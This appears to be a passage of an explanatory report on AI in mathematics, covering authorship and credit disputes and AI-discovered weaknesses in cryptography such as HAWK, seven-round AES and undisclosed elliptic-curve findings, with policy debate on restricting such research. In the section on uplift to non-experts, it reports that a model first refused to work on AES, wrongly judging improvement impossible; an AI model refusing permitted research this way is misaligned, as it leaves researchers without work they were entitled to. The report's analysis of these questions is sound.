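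Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI copied anything, but OpenAI says the rumour prompted its effort, and knowing that a problem may be within reach is useful. How much credit each side deserves depends on what OpenAI's staff knew, how they prompted the agents and what data trained the model. None of this affects whether the proof is valid, because Lean would accept the same proof even if the agents had copied every idea in it. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story because both teams relied heavily on their work.

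Two features of this priority dispute pass the test for a distinctive risk, though such disputes are much older than AI. OpenAI's agents went from a rumour to a proof in less than a week, and a company that competes with mathematicians may also hold their drafts. Tao wrote on Mastodon that people may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions. Secrecy is not new, since Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in near isolation for seven years, but no rival could have finished his proof within a week of hearing about his approach.

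### Two identical papers

A thought experiment compares two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. Either both proofs are valid or neither is. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* locates the difference between the papers in how each relates to the people who do mathematics.

How much the difference matters depends on what the reader wants. An engineer who needs the theorem can use either paper. A hiring committee can treat the human-written paper as evidence that its author can do such work, but the generated one might show only that someone wrote a good prompt. A student with a question about the proof can expect the human author to answer it. Whoever submitted the generated paper may be able to answer too, but only after studying it. The mathematician Daniel Litt has argued that universities and journals used mathematical text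 as a sign of both progress and expertise, and that they now have to judge the two separately.

This loss meets the test for a distinctive risk more clearly than the other harms do, because the mathematics is the same in both cases and only the evidence about the author changes. Committees can recover some of that evidence by asking candidates to explain their proofs aloud. Young mathematicians probably have the most to lose, since they have few other ways to show what they can do.

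### Whether an AI can be an author

The Leiden Declaration states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers disagrees. In a passage that Harris quotes, he imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there and formalises its solutions. Gowers writes that "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for" in that case. Hales agrees, and both regard an AI as the rightful author of the unit-distance counterexample. The paper that presented it lists only "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI holds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was found.

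Harris thinks an author has to intend to be one. If falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he argues, the blocks would not be its author. He also notes that courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the gas leak at Bhopal, but nobody blamed the leaking tank. Gowers could answer that a system which chooses its own problems is much less like a tank or a pile of blocks. Harris does not expect argument to settle the matter, because he regards authorship as a social convention. Physicists have already had to adapt their convention, and in 1988 one large particle-physics collaboration decided to make all its physicists authors of its physics papers.

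Part of the disagreement arises because an author's name identifies both who found the result and who will answer for it. A paper could separate these roles by stating that a model found the proof and naming a person who takes responsibility for publishing it. Even in Gowers's example, somebody has to decide to release the proofs, and that person can correct or withdraw them.

People who hide an AI's contribution take credit they have not earned. Mathematicians have sometimes done this to one another, but a human victim can complain and produce old drafts. If someone puts their own name on a chatbot's proof, usually only they and the company that runs the chatbot have a record of where the proof came from.

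## Mathematical discoveries that break codes, 1970 to December 2026

A few mathematical results affect people outside mathematics, because whoever has them can read other people's messages or forge their signatures. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found results of this kind, and that the companies would not publish the methods. There are precedents for this, since governments and companies kept such discoveries secret long before AI.

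### Why some theorems are also capabilities

Public-key encryption lets strangers send someone secret messages using a key that the recipient has published. The best-known system is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman made public in 1977. A toy version works like this:

1. The recipient multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3.
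2. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The secret is the exponent 7. The recipient used the primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then chose 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same. In real keys, the product of the primes commonly has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a product in a reasonable time.

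Nobody has proved that factoring such numbers is hard. People believe it because many mathematicians have looked for a fast method and failed. If someone proved that a procedure quickly factors any large number, the result would be an ordinary theorem, but the procedure would also decrypt messages that RSA protects. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the web with shorter keys, relies on a different problem whose difficulty is also unproved. Pimpale (2026) warned in September that AI might overturn such assumptions, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

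Ciphers such as AES, whose users share a secret key in advance, are less exposed to such discoveries. Their designers can scramble data in ways that have little mathematical structure. A public-key system needs a more structured operation that is easy to carry out but hard to reverse without the private key. People have found only a few suitable operations, and not many specialists have tried to break them.

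Most theorems, even those about primes, do not break codes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not give anyone the factors of a number. A hardness assumption can also be false without practical consequences, as when a tiny speed-up refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in October.

Cryptographers call a system broken if an attack is clearly faster than its designers thought possible, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The best published attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break the curve in this sense, but a billion machines each doing a billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish it.

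### Secret discoveries before AI

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he did not know a practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined GCHQ weeks earlier, found essentially the system now called RSA. The next year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and RSA followed a year later. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

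These discoveries created codes but broke none. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that works on many ciphers, is a closer parallel to the events of 2026. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing DES, which became the US encryption standard in 1977. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, whereas other ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL, were quickly broken.

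Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, explained in 1994 that IBM had designed the cipher to withstand the attack, and had then kept quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which also knew of it. Publishing the attack would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. The unexplained parts of DES, where many people had suspected the NSA of planting a weakness, in fact made it stronger. But the agency had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

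| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key over a public line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

The table cannot include secrets that have never come out, so the typical gap may be longer than these examples suggest.

### The US disputes over publication, 1977 to 1981

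In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research could break arms export laws. At the society's conference that October, Hellman presented his graduate students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student.

In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then began arguing publicly that some research could harm national security and that the agency and universities needed to agree on how to handle it.

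In 1981, a committee of academics and officials proposed that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a committee member, dissented because he thought the restrictions were unnecessary and would damage research. The voluntary scheme went ahead, and public cryptography continued to grow.

The arrangement depended on conditions at the time, when few people did this research, most of them worked at American universities, and discoveries spread mainly through papers.

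### The HAWK and AES findings of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on two ciphers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the general public, had found the attacks.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone built a large enough one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. AES is the most widely used shared-key cipher. The version with the shortest key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's safety margin.

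| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over earlier attacks | Roughly halves the effective key size | 200 to 800 times faster |
| Human role | One researcher gave occasional, mostly organisational advice | One researcher built the software around the model and sent a few messages of encouragement |
| Time to find | About 60 hours | About a week |
| Cost | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
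| Deployed systems affected | None | None |

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and the attack now takes a few hours. Attacking the larger versions, which are the ones people would use, is still impractical. Doubling the key size would restore their strength, but it would make HAWK much less appealing, since its main attraction was that it was small and fast.

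The AES result is less important. The attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice with the same key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack improves modestly on work from 2013, but the improvement is only theoretical because nobody can run the attack.

The HAWK attack was also easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can run it on a small key and see whether it recovers the secret, much as anyone can multiply Cole's factors. The AES attack took two researchers nearly a month to verify. Much of the work in AI cryptanalysis may therefore be separating real attacks from convincing mistakes.

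HAWK is the more worrying example because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model combined known tools more thoroughly than the human reviewers had. If other public-key systems have weaknesses of this kind, AI is well suited to finding them. Fortunately, HAWK was still a candidate at the time. In 2022 human researchers had likewise broken another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on an ordinary computer.

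### What is known about uplift to non-experts

The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Anthropic says the people who checked the AES attack were also not experts in cryptography, and spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate it. The messages to the model contained almost no technical content. The model at first refused to work on AES on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and the researcher mainly told it to keep looking for something new.

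This is good evidence that specialists are no longer always necessary, but weak evidence about what an ordinary person could do. Anthropic's researchers had an unreleased model, large budgets, academics they could consult, and experience managing AI agents. The company chose to publish its two strongest results and did not report how many other ciphers it had attacked without success. No one gave the same task to people without AI, or to novices using it.

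Anthropic and its academic partners released CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing language models. Like the test on Erdős problems, it measures what a model achieves alone, not how much a model adds to what people can do.

The difficulty of checking results only partly protects the public. A novice who asked for an attack on AES might receive a plausible but wrong answer and be unable to tell. But non-experts can confirm a working attack by running it: if a bank's computer accepts a forged signature, the attack works. So the attacks that are easiest for non-experts to use are also the easiest for them to check.

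### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In the notice, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency attributed part of the urgency to AI companies' discoveries about cryptography already in use. On the same day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement, assessing that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

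Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It described a theoretical attack that would need an enormous quantum computer. Many people assumed the NSA was responding to that research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ruled this out on 3 December. Whitehouse said the undisclosed discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned other algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

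In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The post-quantum standards were not affected. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

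They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say what an attack would cost, how much of the work people had done, or whether both companies had found the same weakness.

### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders have had to infer which algorithms are affected. In the post *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. The NSA told operators to look for systems that used those curves, but accepted a larger curve and RSA as temporary substitutes. It also endorsed combining old and new encryption in a way it had previously advised against, which suggested it was in a hurry.

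The list also had a more innocent explanation. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the listed algorithms are not approved for these networks anyway, and that the guidance did not describe them as broken. But later reports favoured Valsorda's reading. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him a common 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. A few days later, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that the weakness was in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer.

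It is reasonable to believe that a real weakness exists. AI companies benefit from seeming to have powerful models, but they are also paying for an early migration, and the NSA and its British counterpart had no obvious reason to exaggerate for them. However, Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so these sources are not fully independent.

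It is much harder to say how serious the weakness is. After being briefed, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Others reported that RSA was safe. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised companies to upgrade quickly. Valsorda took the phrase "immediate and widespread" to mean that an attack might be barely practical and very expensive. All of these statements fit an attack that only a rich government could carry out, and most also fit an attack that nobody could carry out.

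Unlike the Riemann proof, the December findings come with no file to check, so anyone who doubts them can only decide how much to trust the people who have seen them.

### Showing that an attack exists without revealing it

People can prove they have a method without revealing it. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia solved thirty cubic equations set by a rival and kept his method secret. Cryptographers have often set similar public challenges. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number, and some 600 volunteers did so in 1994.

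A company with an attack on elliptic curves could do something similar. Independent cryptographers could generate a public key from the digits of π, so that nobody could have known the matching secret key in advance. If the company then published the secret key, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second. The company must have used a new method, because no published method could have found the key.

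This works only if the company can afford to run the attack at full size. It could instead solve a smaller challenge that is still too large for known methods, but outsiders would then have to estimate how the computation required grows with the size of the key.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. For a small example, take the powers of 5 and keep only their remainders on division by 23. Peggy wants to convince Victor that she knows a secret x for which 5ˣ leaves remainder 8. (It is 6, but Victor doesn't know that, and with numbers of realistic size he could not work it out.)

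1. Peggy picks a random number r, say 3, and sends Victor the remainder of 5ʳ, which is 10.
2. Victor tosses a coin. On heads he asks for r, and on tails he asks for r + x.
3. On heads, Peggy sends 3, and Victor checks that 5³ leaves remainder 10. On tails, she sends 9, and he checks that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

If Peggy didn't know x, she could prepare a good answer to one of the questions but not both, since anyone who knew both r and r + x could subtract to find x. She would therefore fail half the time, and would survive 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million. Victor learns nothing about x, because each answer he receives is just a random number. (Sums above 22 start again from 1, so even r + x gives nothing away.)

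Victor cannot use a record of the tosses to convince anyone else, because he and Peggy could have agreed on them beforehand. Pollack and Easwaran found the same problem with lists of passed primality tests. Cryptographers solve it by calculating the tosses from all of Peggy's first messages, in a way she cannot predict or control.

If nobody uses the key, Peggy might as well publish x. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for proving facts about the attack itself. The company could commit to a hidden program and prove that it had recovered several medium-sized keys in far fewer steps than any published method needs. Such proofs take a lot of extra computing, and someone would still have to judge whether the result would hold for full-sized keys.

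Anthropic came close to this with HAWK when it recovered keys for a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge, but it also published the method. The companies' statement on the December findings includes neither a solved challenge nor a zero-knowledge proof.

They may have had a good reason. Either demonstration can hide the method, but both reveal which system is weak and roughly how weak, which would help rivals decide where to look. This reason is weaker once newspapers have named the system, and a demonstration would then mostly help the people deciding how much to spend on replacing it.

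### Arguments that the risk is not new

The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". This is true, so AI did not make anyone's encryption weaker. But the danger to users also depends on who knows about a weakness. FEAL was just as weak in 1989 as in 1990, when Biham and Shamir's attack became public and many more people could use it.

If a weakness has always existed, someone may have found it earlier. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of this one, partly because it removed 256-bit curves from its approved list in 2015. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though he may not know everything the NSA knows. The history of differential cryptanalysis makes Wang's suspicion plausible but does not show that it is true.

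Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust a cipher because it has withstood serious attacks, and should therefore welcome AI as a new way of testing ciphers. The broken candidates HAWK and SIKE support her argument, since each attack was a serious setback for the designers but did the public almost no harm. The argument is weaker for systems already in use, where a successful attack leaves people exposed until they can replace the system. It also depends on the results of attacks being made public. DES withstood differential cryptanalysis in 1974, but this could not reassure the public until they learned of it.

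Goldwasser also argues that slowing down honest research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She supports withholding the details of dangerous findings while people prepare defences. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her want to continue their research, so none of them is neutral. The precedents give her mixed support, since outsiders matched GCHQ's discoveries within four years but IBM and the NSA kept their lead for sixteen. In both cases, the people who knew withheld publication without stopping the research, which is closer to the policy Goldwasser recommends than to slowing research down. Withholding publication gave them time to strengthen their own systems.

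### Arguments that AI changes the risk

Claude took about 60 hours to find what HAWK's reviewers had missed in two years. Human discoveries can be just as sudden, as in the case of SIKE, but a company can run its model on many systems at once. This matters because organisations take years to replace encryption. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that equipment bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years. Matishak and Martin report that the US government has given agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

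Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, put the problem as a simple inequality. Let m be the number of years it takes to replace a system, s the number of years its messages must stay secret, and a the number of years until an adversary has a working attack. Messages are at risk if

m + s > a

because a message sent just before the replacement must stay secret for another s years, and adversaries can record it now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay private for twenty. They are safe only if no adversary has an attack within 24 years. Forged signatures are a smaller problem, since a forgery is useful only while people still accept the old signatures, so m < a is enough. If a is 16, as with differential cryptanalysis, the hospital's signatures are safe but its records are not. If a is 2, neither is safe.

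Slow replacement is not a distinctive risk of AI, because m and s would be the same if a professor had found the attack. AI makes the risk worse by reducing a. How much worse depends largely on how many others could make the same discovery. In the 1970s very few organisations could have found differential cryptanalysis. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within a short time, and acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". If both found the same weakness, others will probably find it soon.

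Official warnings may bring that day closer. OpenAI began its successful attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved it. In December two governments let anyone with a strong model know that there was something to find. Yet without their warning, few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption.

The reduced need for specialists is probably new too. Cocks had been at GCHQ for only a few weeks when he made his discovery, but he was a trained number theorist and had the central idea himself, while the researcher who worked on HAWK mostly managed the project.

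A few companies and governments have held such knowledge before, as IBM and the NSA did in 1974, and their secrecy was open to the same criticism. But IBM could protect its secret by asking a small group of employees to say nothing. A company that sells access to similar models must also stop customers from using them to rediscover the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models for this reason. Someone who stole the model might be able to rediscover the attack without stealing the result. This risk is distinctive in a way that secrecy alone is not, because a model may be able to find other attacks, while a published paper contains only one.

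### Whether to restrict the research

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI companies' work on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the account to two people familiar with the matter. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency was considering limits on what commercial users could do with AI in cryptography.

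These proposals go further than the 1981 arrangement, which covered finished papers and left the decision to their authors. A first look would come before publication, possibly before anyone else knew the result existed. Requiring clearances would restrict who could do the research at all, and could exclude the many academic cryptographers who are not US citizens.

Some of this is defensible. A paper on the December attack could do real damage before organisations had replaced the affected systems, and the companies themselves agreed to withhold it. Limits on commercial models also address the risk most specific to AI, but they would be hard to draw well because someone testing a cipher to repair it asks much the same questions as someone trying to break it.

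Clearances and a pause are harder to defend. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. If American laboratories stop while foreign ones continue, the pause gives adversaries time without helping defenders learn which systems to replace first.

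Soghoian objects mainly to who would decide. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep secret some weaknesses that the public would want repaired. He would have NIST speak for the government and let briefed cryptographers explain the findings in public. He also warns that vague announcements can cause a rushed migration, which costs more and can take important systems offline. NIST's statement on 3 December told organisations to move faster but named no algorithms.
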